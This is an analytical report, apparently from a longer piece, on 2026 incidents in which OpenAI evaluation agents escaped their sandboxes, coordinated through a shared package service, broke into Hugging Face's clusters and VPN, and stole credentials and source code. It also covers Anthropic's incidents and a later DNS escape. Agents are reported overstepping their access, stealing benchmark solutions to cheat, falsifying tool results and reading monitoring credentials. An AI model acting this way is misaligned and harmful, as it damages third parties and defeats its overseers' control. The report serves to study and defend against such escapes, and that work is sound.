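In the earlier calculation about agents that share discoveries, every agent adopted any method that one of them found, so a single escape became a thousand. Adoption in July was more uneven. Among the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined in. But METR found falsified tool results in only about 7% of transcripts, although the tools for producing them were on the board for any agent to copy. Using these tools was risky because a mistake could crash the agent's own run.

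Most agents never used the board. The 1,200 that did would be 12% of the total even if OpenAI had launched only 10,000. The board probably turned some agents that would have stayed on task into attackers, and agents that were already looking for a way to cheat were probably also more likely to find it. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so the agents that used it were not a random sample.

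Copies of the same model also behaved alike without any contact. An agent set up the main board about five hours after an earlier one was created, without knowing that the earlier one existed. The two agents that OpenAI names as getting root on 9 July did so independently. Training is one possible explanation. OpenAI found that the research model had learned to use improvised channels and probe its surroundings before these evaluations started, and had sometimes earned reward for it.

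The agents did not act as a check on one another. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about what was happening and found between three and six, none of which sent a warning.

### 19 July: from the package service to the cloud account

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. OpenAI stopped its agents only after they later took a series of actions against its own systems. OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the attack, so they are separate evidence about what lay behind the isolation boundaries.

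Agents in earlier runs stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, then left key material in a part of the service's storage that anyone could read without logging in. In a later evaluation run, agents based on a different internal model found this material, which was still valid six days after the theft, and could use it to issue themselves administrator credentials. Each run had started with its own fresh container, but the stolen material was in the shared service.

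Agents also used a publicly known flaw in the host's Linux kernel to escape one of Artifactory's containers and gain root on the host. This host ran the package service, so a stronger sandbox around the agents' code would not have protected it. Running Artifactory in a microVM might have protected the host by giving the service its own kernel.

According to OpenAI, the agents spread rapidly from there. They became administrators of the Kubernetes cluster and started a pod with access to its host's files. They obtained tokens for the service that stored the environment's secrets, the cloud identity service that controls permissions, and the system that builds and tests software. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

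The agents then changed their own network boundary by using these credentials to create internet-facing load balancers. A load balancer accepts connections and passes them to machines behind it, so these could have let outside traffic into a limited part of the research environment. Until then, the agents had needed indirect routes because someone else set the network rules, but anyone who controlled enough of the cluster could get the credentials to change those rules.

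The exact order of events is uncertain. OpenAI's narrative presents control of the host as the step that let agents move through the connected systems, but its timeline shows that they read the 956 secrets at 14:43 UTC, before they gained root on the named host at 15:59. The tokens used to read the secrets came from a compromised worker machine, which may have been another host. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that one host gave access to everything, although the result fits AWS's warning about what an attacker can do from a Kubernetes host.

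The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, before most of this happened. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

### What rests on OpenAI's word

OpenAI chose the design and wrote the fullest account of its own breach, so it has obvious reasons to present the failure as unforeseeable. In its report, OpenAI calls the evaluation environment secure in a heading and attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That explanation is hard to accept given the events it describes. Agents set up message boards before and after the rebuild, reached the internet in May and again in July, and took administrator control of Artifactory three times.

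The report also emphasizes previously unknown flaws in JFrog's product. JFrog confirms that OpenAI's models found these flaws in self-hosted installations and that they could give unintended internet access. But the message board in May did not depend on a flaw, OpenAI chose to share the credential, and the kernel flaw of 19 July was publicly known.

Other parts of the report are easier to believe because they embarrass OpenAI. The company had little to gain from disclosing that its staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, or that the agents read its monitoring credentials along with other secrets.

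METR supports OpenAI's account for only part of the period. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. The events of May and 19 July were outside the scope. Checking OpenAI's report was also outside the scope, and METR didn't see that report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR states that it disclosed any important removals there.

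The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and caught these agents making errors. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also says that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

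Despite these limits, METR's finding about the message board is well supported. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and, for 99 of them, found an agent in its transcripts that wrote or probably wrote the message. The figures that depend on classifying behaviour, such as the 700 agents in the attack, are less certain.

### Which boundaries held

The table gives each boundary's result as OpenAI reports it. For the agents' containers it also draws on METR.

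| Boundary | Did it hold? | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents' runs | No, from 12 May | Other runs' messages, files and methods |
| Block on direct internet connections | Yes, in the one attempt described in detail (9 July) | The public internet |
| Limits on requests through Artifactory | No, on 26 May and again on 8 July | The public internet |
| WebCache's central rules | No, on 26 May, because agents used an outside relay | Sites that the relay could contact |
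| Administrator access to Artifactory | No, on 26 June, 13 July and 19 July | Software that many workloads install; control of the service |
| Agent's container | No, by 9 July | The surrounding virtual machine |
| Agent's virtual machine | No escape reported | The machine underneath |
| Artifactory's container | No, on 19 July | Its host |
| Boundary between the cluster and the cloud account | No, on 19 July | Stored secrets, identity service, load balancers |
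| Boundary between the research environment and customer products | No effect on customers reported | Customer data and OpenAI's public services |

A "yes" in this table is weaker evidence than a "no". One refused connection doesn't prove that the outbound controls would have stopped every other attempt, and OpenAI doesn't say whether agents ever tried to reach its customer systems.

### Would workload isolation have worked?

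OpenAI already ran each agent in its own container, a form of workload isolation, and agents got out of those containers. The block on direct connections, which looks most like a traditional network control, is one of the few boundaries with a recorded success. The record therefore doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI relied on network isolation, that this failed, and that workload isolation would have prevented the attack.

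The agents also didn't need to break out of their containers to reach the internet. They reached it through Artifactory on 26 May and early on 8 July, before the first root access that OpenAI reports. If OpenAI had put every agent in a flawless microVM in April, the agents could still have exchanged notes in May, taken over Artifactory in June and reached Hugging Face in July, because each step began with a request they were allowed to send. Stronger execution boundaries would have mattered for other problems, such as the falsified tool results.

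Separate identities would have helped more, provided Artifactory enforced separate permissions. If each run had been able to read approved packages but not write anything another run could see, the notes of 12 May would have been impossible. OpenAI could also have traced each message to a run as soon as somebody noticed the board. But an agent with administrator control can change permissions, and agents gained that control through flaws OpenAI didn't know about. Separate identities would have delayed the agents and made them easier to catch, but would not have reliably contained them.

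The control most relevant to the escape is a limit on the connections Artifactory can make, enforced outside Artifactory. Agents could make the service contact addresses they chose, so this limit was either absent or far too loose. GitLab recommends a firewall rule that lets such a service contact only the registries it needs. That rule would have blocked requests to any other address even when agents exploited the flaw, just as the outbound controls blocked the agent on 9 July.

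Such a rule is a workload-level boundary because it encloses one service. OpenAI had isolated the agents but had not isolated the service they could all use as strictly. This supports workload boundaries in general, but only if the operator also treats shared services as workloads and assumes that an agent may take control of them.

A list of approved registries would still have left a gap, because agents can publish packages on them. On 13 July, agents regained administrator control of Artifactory with the help of a package that they had put on an outside platform and that Artifactory then fetched. If that platform had been on the approved list, the firewall would have let the package in. Closing this gap would also require restricting which packages Artifactory may fetch, making it less useful to agents whose tasks need unusual software.

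## Incident evidence: Hugging Face's clusters and a container hosted on Modal

On 11 July, agents ran a command inside Hugging Face, less than four days after they first got out through the rebuilt package service at OpenAI. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that users upload, and its machines have to open those files to process them. It did this on several production Kubernetes clusters, so the incident shows how a working business's boundaries performed against the same agents.

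Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It reported that an attacker had started on one data-processing worker, gained control of its host, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face followed with a forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's report of 26 August covers the same events from the attacking side.

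The forensic timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, across the whole campaign and not only inside Hugging Face. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 28% of these actions took place on 9 and 10 July, when the agents were still preparing the attack from elsewhere.

### From one worker to several clusters

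The agents got in through the workers that open uploaded datasets and return information about them, such as the first few rows. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, a hostile dataset made one worker disclose its settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents had not yet run any commands there, but 26 minutes later the credentials were on their message board. Another agent then used one of them from outside to obtain credentials for cloud storage.

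A stronger sandbox around the worker would have made no difference to this step, because the worker already held the secrets it read. Keeping those secrets in a credential broker would have helped.

Agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07 the same day, and eventually ran code on 41 workers. They probably reached most of these without lateral movement. OpenAI describes agents gaining control of further workers by sending the same kind of hostile dataset again, so many of the 41 seem to have been compromised separately through a flaw they shared. Boundaries between identical workers can't prevent this kind of failure, because each worker has the same flaw.

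The agent next gained root on at least one production host, at 19:53 according to noze, less than four hours after the first command. It used the worker's Kubernetes access to enter another workload that already had special privileges on the host. OpenAI mentions no kernel flaw at this step, and the permissions came from how Hugging Face had set up its cluster, so a microVM around the worker might not have blocked this route either.

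Around the same time, the agents read a Kubernetes secret containing 136 keys, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis on a security company's blog. Over that weekend they collected credentials for production databases, several public clouds, the code repositories, the company's messaging platform and its VPN. They may not have needed control of the host for this, since in OpenAI's timeline they found a key for the code repositories at 19:32, before the time noze gives for root access.

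Each of those keys gave access to another system, and an attacker could use most of them without touching the host again. Reading one secret probably widened the blast radius more than taking over 40 extra workers did, because the workers all did the same job and gave access to much the same resources.

Shortly before midnight, an agent used a token from a compromised worker to read another credential, which belonged to the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. The agent used that credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtain what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to one cluster. Neither company claims that listing the destinations gave the agents control of them. noze reports that the credential was shared and had more privileges than Hugging Face had intended.

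Early on 12 July, agents created a pod in a separate, connected cluster that Hugging Face used for sandboxes. The pod had access to its host's network, processes and files. Soon afterwards, another agent created a pod in a second connected cluster. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

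The AWS guidance described earlier treats the cluster as the only strong boundary that Kubernetes itself provides. Hugging Face had separate clusters, but its workers could read a credential for a management tool that could reach many of them. The separation between those clusters therefore depended on the tool's permissions. Splitting one cluster into ten adds little protection against an attacker who finds a widely readable credential for managing all ten.

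Some boundaries held, or at least the damage stopped short of them. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had changed public models, datasets or the applications it hosts for users. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. OpenAI's report describes a near miss on 13 July, when agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which made the company's automated tests run their code. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached production.

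### The VPN key

Hugging Face required a valid credential for access to its private code repositories and used network restrictions to limit where connections could come from. The agents found a key for the repositories at 19:32 on 11 July and a key for the VPN at 20:18. Both keys were in Kubernetes secrets, so anyone who could read those secrets could get past both protections.

The VPN was a Tailscale product. The stolen key was an auth key, which lets a machine join the network without a person logging in. It was reusable and, according to Global Nerdy (2026), had no expiry date. Tailscale (2026) reports that agents copied the key to sandboxes outside Hugging Face and used it to enrol 181 machines. One enrolled machine already had all the access the key could give, so the high count probably reflects how often the agents started new sandboxes.

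Each new machine received the tag that Hugging Face used for its continuous integration (CI) machines, which test code automatically. The tag gave it all the access a CI machine had. According to Global Nerdy, an enrolled machine could see 22 others on the network, including routers to internal subnets and a connector for the code repositories.

One of the enrolled machines was a container that agents had taken over on 9 July, hosted on the cloud service Modal. According to OpenAI's timeline, the container joined the VPN at 22:59 on 12 July, and the agents then listed every repository that their stolen key could open. By 00:50 they were downloading source code through the VPN. They took four private repositories in all.

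This episode is the clearest example in the 2026 reports of network location being treated as proof of identity. The container ran on Modal's computers and belonged to a Modal customer, and Hugging Face had never configured it. Once it joined the VPN, its traffic came from inside the network, so it passed the restriction around the repositories. That restriction checked only whether a caller was on the VPN, so it couldn't distinguish a CI job from an intruder, and joining the VPN depended on having a key that anyone could copy.

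The tag identified only a role, although Tailscale describes its product as a zero trust network and might object that it assigns identities. Anyone who held the key could claim that role on any machine in the world. All 181 machines looked like CI machines, so the tag gave the repositories about as much information as an address on an old-fashioned office network would have.

The companies that sell such networks disagree about the lesson, and each sells the remedy it recommends. In Tailscale's account, Avery Pennarun argues that the key didn't need to exist. With workload identity, a CI job would instead present a short-lived token from its cloud provider, which Tailscale would check before admitting the machine. If the operator configures this carefully, nobody can use the token anywhere else. Galeal Zino, chief executive of the competing company NetFoundry, argues that the breach was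 a problem of VPN architecture rather than one badly configured product. His argument appears on the blog Global Nerdy, whose author also works at NetFoundry.

Pennarun's remedy would very likely have kept the Modal container off the network, since the container could not have obtained a CI job's token. It would have been less effective against the machines that agents controlled inside Hugging Face, because a hijacked worker keeps its genuine identity. Zino's objection is stronger for those machines, because a genuine CI machine could also reach much of the internal network, and an attacker who took one over would not have needed a stolen key.

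The network restriction was still of some use because it forced the agents to enrol a machine before they could use the repository key, and enrolment can leave evidence. The agents switched off logging on their own machines, but this could not stop logging at the other end of each connection. Tailscale says its network flow logs record connections from both ends if the customer has turned them on. Those logs can help to reconstruct an attack afterwards, but they can help to limit it only if somebody is watching them.

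### Where the accounts differ

The two companies agree on the route but disagree on several details. The times in the Hugging Face column below come from noze's summary of the company's timeline. The entry on customer content comes from Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*.

| Event | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Root on a production host | 19:53 on 11 July | Evening of 11 July |
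| Outside machine joins the VPN | 21:23 on 11 July | 22:59 on 12 July |
| Administrator access to clusters | 22:43 on 11 July, on several clusters | Around midnight, on one cluster; a privileged pod in another early on 12 July |
| Customer content taken | ExploitGym solutions in five datasets | Rows from private datasets and private files from CyberGym, another security benchmark |

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's VPN times are more than 25 hours apart, but they may be for different machines. Hugging Face's could be the time of the first of the 181 enrolments, while OpenAI's is for the container on Modal. If so, the agents were on the internal network a day before they began downloading source code, and the restriction around the repositories delayed them for less time than it appears from OpenAI's timeline.

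The number of clusters matters more for judging the blast radius. OpenAI's summary lists administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, and elsewhere its report describes that access as read-only. Yet the same report also describes administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI's August conference talk also described administrator access on more than one. Hatagale puts the number at two. The lower count seems to depend on a narrow definition of administrator access. An agent that can start a pod with access to the host's files has most of what an attacker would want from an administrator's account.

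The two companies may be describing some of the same customer content in different words, but OpenAI's list is broader. It includes a 731 MB file from a user's private account and ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face has revised its description of the datasets and its figure for the length of the campaign since July. Such corrections are normal after an incident, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single count.

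Outsiders can check only parts of the companies' account. The agents stored working files in public repositories, and *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, describes what a threat intelligence team recovered from two of them. The team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads run from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July. This period is only about 8% of the campaign's duration, but it coincides with the hours when the agents moved from workers to clusters, so there is independent evidence that the escalation happened when both companies say it did.

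Other outside evidence suggests that the company accounts of the incident are incomplete. Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers told Reuters that this appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had disclosed, but they found no evidence that the May attempts led to a breach.

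### A host credential with narrow permissions

One agent at Hugging Face, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, made much less progress than the others. It repeated the attack that other agents had used to run code on a worker, then obtained temporary credentials belonging to the worker's host. These let it read information about that host and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read Kubernetes secrets.

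Least privilege worked as designed here, because Kubernetes checked what this host was allowed to do. The credential was genuine and the request came from inside the cluster, so a system that trusted callers by location would have had no reason to refuse it. On another worker of the same kind, a different agent used the worker's own token to read the credential for the cluster management tool, and from there reached other clusters. Both agents had entered through the same service, and the difference in what they could reach came largely from the permissions on the credentials they used.

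The agents used different models, so this isn't a clean natural experiment. The internal research model behind most of the attack was trained to be unusually persistent, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the GPT-5.6 agent kept trying or whether it looked for the worker's own token. If it had looked, it might have gone as far as the others, because the refusal limited what one credential could do and the worker held more than one.

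A boundary had already failed before this limit was tested, because code on the worker should not have been able to obtain the host's credentials. Narrow permissions for the host's account also don't help much once an attacker has root on the host, where the secrets of every pod on the machine are available. The case supports the fairly modest claim that tight permissions can stop a stolen credential from giving access to a whole cluster.

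### Root inside one container on Modal

Modal runs code for its customers in the cloud. One customer had used it to host an application for the CyberGym benchmark, which anyone on the public internet could reach without logging in. Agents ran code in the application's container at 08:30 on 9 July, and by 20:16 two of them had a full command line in it with root privileges.

Modal says the agents did not get any further into its systems and that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Shivam reports that Hugging Face came to the same conclusion. Hugging Face's evidence included recovered logs of the agents' activity in the container, which would show what the agents did there but not necessarily the state of the underlying machine. The finding therefore depends mostly on Modal's own account, and Modal has a commercial interest in it.

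One customer's application was unsecured, and an attacker had root inside the container for days, but if Modal's account is correct, its other customers lost nothing. An operator running a thousand agents would want the same result if one of them installed a malicious package.

The container's boundary protected its neighbours on Modal, but its open internet connection made it a convenient base for attacking Hugging Face and others. The agents used the container to forward requests, query other companies' services with stolen credentials and publish results where other agents could read them. On 12 July they used it to join Hugging Face's VPN. The container seems to have had a limit on execution but none on egress. Modal's customer may have needed outside connections for the application to work, but an operator who runs bug-fixing agents could be far stricter.

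The case is weak evidence about how strong Modal's sandbox is, because neither company reports that the agents tried to escape from it. The agents already had the root access and open route to the internet that they needed, and the host offered nothing obvious to help them find benchmark solutions. At OpenAI, by contrast, agents left their containers when that helped with their task. OpenAI also doesn't name the isolation software that Modal used, so readers can't credit the result to a microVM, gVisor or an ordinary container from its report alone.

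### How hard the agents tried

Hugging Face found that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Many of these failures must have been requests that a control refused, but the published accounts describe only a handful of them. The refused host credential is one of the few that OpenAI explains in enough detail to analyse, and it may not be typical. Neither company has published the number of attempts against each kind of boundary, so readers can't calculate how often each one held.

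Many failures would be weak evidence about boundaries anyway, because an agent can fail by mistyping a command or guessing the wrong address, without encountering any control.

The agents' aims also affected how far the damage went. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions to cheat on their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the forensic timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. An attacker who wanted to destroy data or hold it to ransom would have used the same access differently.

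Hatagale reports that access policies in Hugging Face's cloud accounts refused the agents' real attempts to change resources. It also reports that the agents' destructive requests were dry runs, in which the cloud provider checks a request and simulates it without carrying it out. The refusals are evidence that a permission boundary held, but the dry runs are not, because they would have left the resources intact even if the agents had had full permission to delete everything.

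## What operators report changing, and what critics dispute

OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it began closing the routes they had used that same day. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described larger changes to how they run agents. Nearly all the evidence about these changes comes from the companies themselves. In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

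### OpenAI's emergency steps

OpenAI required every workload in its research container environment to run in a microVM and at first denied them any outbound network access. It blocked their access to the package service, Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. It also deleted private links to WebCache, added controls against creating internet-facing load balancers, and started rebuilding the compromised cluster. By 25 July it had stopped all training and inference on the research model behind most of the attack.

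These are the firmest claims in OpenAI's account because most describe finished actions. The changes also closely match what happened in the incident. Removing Artifactory closed the agents' main way out, and the microVMs replaced containers that agents had already escaped. But the environment existed to give agents packages and, in some cases, web pages, so an operator can't run it for long without outside connections or a package service.

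### A design that expects parts to fail

In the design it described on 26 August, OpenAI assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or host. It wants an attacker who takes over an entire cluster to have few or no paths out of it.

High-risk or untrusted code written by models must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Each sandbox has its own network controls, and the cluster's infrastructure applies a second, independent set. High-risk workloads must not have internet access, either directly or through an intermediary, though some can use a service that holds cached web content. Other research workloads can fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves each case.

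OpenAI strengthened both kinds of boundary because each protects against failures of the other. An agent that escapes its sandbox and takes over the host may be able to change the rules the host enforces, but a firewall elsewhere in the cluster would still limit where the agent can connect. The outer boundary also covers shared services such as Artifactory, whose connections the sandboxes' own rules didn't control.

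The cluster boundary can't replace the inner boundary because it doesn't separate the agents from one another. But if OpenAI had replaced its network-level controls with better sandboxes, it would have lost one of the few controls shown to have blocked an agent in July.

Two layers of isolation help much more if they fail independently. If each independently failed one time in 100, both would fail together one time in 10,000. But if one stolen cloud credential could rewrite both sets of rules, the second layer would add no protection against whoever stole it. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials that let them change part of their own network boundary, and OpenAI now wants technical controls that prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries.

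OpenAI also argues that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them at once. The July agents didn't have to, because later runs could reuse what earlier ones had stolen. Extra layers delay an attacker, but the delay helps only if the operator notices the first failure and cancels whatever the attacker gained from it.

OpenAI lists the whole design under the heading "Changes made", although much of it was unfinished in August. OpenAI was still narrowing outbound access across its clusters, isolating or replacing supporting services, and developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company.

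### Hugging Face and Anthropic

OpenAI says Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them on 20 July. Replacing a key locks out anyone who copied the old one, but doesn't change which programs can read the new one. To close the routes that agents took through its clusters, Hugging Face would also need to block workers from accessing their hosts' credentials and narrow each token's permissions. Workload identity could replace the reusable key that let outside machines join its VPN.

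Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) followed incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests in an outside partner's environment. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic reports that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It has also tightened the isolated environments its workloads run in. The first change strengthens a boundary around a group of machines, while the others apply to individual services and workloads, so Anthropic, too, worked on both network-level and workload-level isolation. It retired some shared internal services as well, which removes places where agents might meet, such as the one OpenAI's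 agents found in Artifactory.

Most of this work came before the July disclosures. Anthropic says its security team began a company-wide effort in early April, and that it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort couldn't have prevented the incidents, because they happened on someone else's machines, and a strict boundary around a company's own clusters has no effect on a copy of its model that a partner runs elsewhere. Anthropic concedes that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

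Its direct response was a set of practices for everyone who tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The test should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, with the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should check the configuration before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs live internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned scope.

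Anthropic says it resumed external cyber evaluations with these practices in place. It doesn't describe any independent check that partners follow them.

| Operator | Change | What it covers | Status in the available account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MicroVM requirement | Each workload in the research container environment | In force from 20 July |
| OpenAI | Removal of Artifactory | A shared service | Done |
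| OpenAI | Tighter limits on outbound connections | Research clusters | Under way on 26 August |
| OpenAI | Isolation or replacement of supporting services | Each service that high-risk workloads can reach | Under way on 26 August |
| Hugging Face | New credentials | Two stolen credentials | Done by 20 July, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Default-deny egress | Computing clusters | Reported as done by 31 August |
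| Anthropic | Identity checks before communication | Internal services | Reported as done by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Move to stronger isolation | High-risk internal cyber sandboxes | Reported as done by 31 August |

### A way out through DNS

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) recounts the incident from OpenAI's own report. The agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web.

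When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other search engines but couldn't reach them. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. The environment's DNS resolver could still reach the public internet, and the agent used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France succeeded, the agent sent 18 more, including four about how to search or browse the web.

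The resolver gave the agent a transitive path, as Artifactory had in July. OpenAI's August plan had promised technical controls against such paths for high-risk workloads. The incident shows that two months of urgent work had left a well-known type of gap open. It doesn't show that the finished design failed, because OpenAI was still building it. Kahn (2026) judges in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades after July had proved insufficient.

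OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring raised an alert, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it manually. OpenAI's August plan called for staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out danger within 30 minutes.

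This was still a large improvement on the spring, when 40 days passed between the agents' first internet access and the shutdown of Artifactory. The September agent also did far less with its access, as far as OpenAI has reported.

OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, and added blocking controls at two independent layers. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had already penalised the behaviour. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg, the source for The Straits Times' report, that the question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a "Band-Aid" and restart.

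OpenAI returned to the subject on 23 October with *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline environments with several layers of isolation and the resumption of frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries (red-teaming) and groups what they found under three headings: escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating across isolated tasks. Each heading matches a kind of boundary that had mattered in the summer, so the tests suggest that better virtual machines hadn't solved the problem.

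### Few outside checks

No outsider appears to have published a test of either company's new design. METR's August investigation covered what OpenAI's agents did in June and July. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate findings and identify improvements, but it was working for OpenAI. OpenAI ran the October red-teaming with its own models, which was useful for finding flaws, but outsiders can't easily judge how many remain.

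Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts, and staff may share confidential information with it. This should help establish what happened. The investigation isn't a test of Anthropic's clusters, although METR might learn something about them.

Anthropic's internal search also shows why outside checks are worth having. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. That review missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only after it began assembling material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

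In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), computer scientist James Mickens calls the companies' explanations plausible but says the public can't fully verify them. He understands why OpenAI might not want to describe its sandboxes in detail, but points out that more people looking at a system will find more of its problems. An operator could partly resolve this conflict between secrecy and scrutiny by giving selected testers private access and letting them publish the results. Mickens has a professional interest in the question because his research group works on making sandbox escapes harder.

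### Would a properly configured sandbox have been enough?

The chief executive of the software company Coder argues in TechRadar that the events of July would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He says many sandboxes are badly built and lack ordinary protections such as access controls and privilege separation. As a vendor, Coder benefits if customers believe that containment depends on choosing better software.

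Others who don't sell the same product have said similar things. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought that an open-weights model from 2025 could have escaped in this way, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. Ptacek wrote that by 22 July, before OpenAI had published its full account. Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and had failed to take basic preventive measures. Saxe has since co-founded a security company.

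Considerable evidence supports them. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, a firewall rule limiting Artifactory's own connections would have blocked the main route out. Staff there also rebuilt the service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

But agents also found flaws in Artifactory that its developer didn't know about, and an operator can't configure a sandbox against every unknown flaw. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who tried to confine GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough for an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to attack, including harmless-looking features such as a display. A microVM leaves out much of that software,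 so this result doesn't apply to it directly. OpenAI's findings on hardened virtual machines are more relevant, but they don't include a published escape rate that operators could use to compare products.

"Properly configured" also needs a definition that someone can check before an attack. If any escape counts as proof that the configuration was wrong, the claim can't be disproved and doesn't help an operator decide whether a sandbox is safe. In September, for example, OpenAI's staff presumably believed that the agent's environment was offline.

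### Removing the network altogether

An operator could give the sandbox no network route and supply its packages as read-only files. In the example of the thousand bug-fixing agents, each sandbox would start with a copy of the repository and the packages its project needs. The operator's software would collect the patch from outside the sandbox when the agent finished. Agents couldn't leave notes on a package mirror or contact a chatbot through a DNS resolver, because they could reach neither.

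The agent still has to communicate with its model, but this traffic doesn't have to start in the sandbox. On 17 November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three tools for what they call an external sandbox. The agent's program runs outside the sandbox and sends in only the code that needs to be executed. An operator can therefore close the sandbox's network completely without cutting the agent off from the model. The operator then has to protect the program outside, because it reads output from code that may be hostile.

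The main drawback of isolation is that it limits the work agents can do. A bug fix may need a package that nobody predicted, and research tasks often need current web pages. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations require internet access, and OpenAI's August plan keeps a cached web service for the same reason.

Cutting off network access can also make an agent try harder to get out of its sandbox. OpenAI found that during training, its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when they lacked the tools or internet access they expected. In September the agent started testing the network only after its permitted search tool failed to help. An offline sandbox therefore works best for tasks the agent can finish offline. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete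 it.

### Messages between sandboxed agents

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mainly evaluates other people's arguments in the dispute. One of his concerns is that one agent can influence another without leaving its own sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did through their shared package cache.

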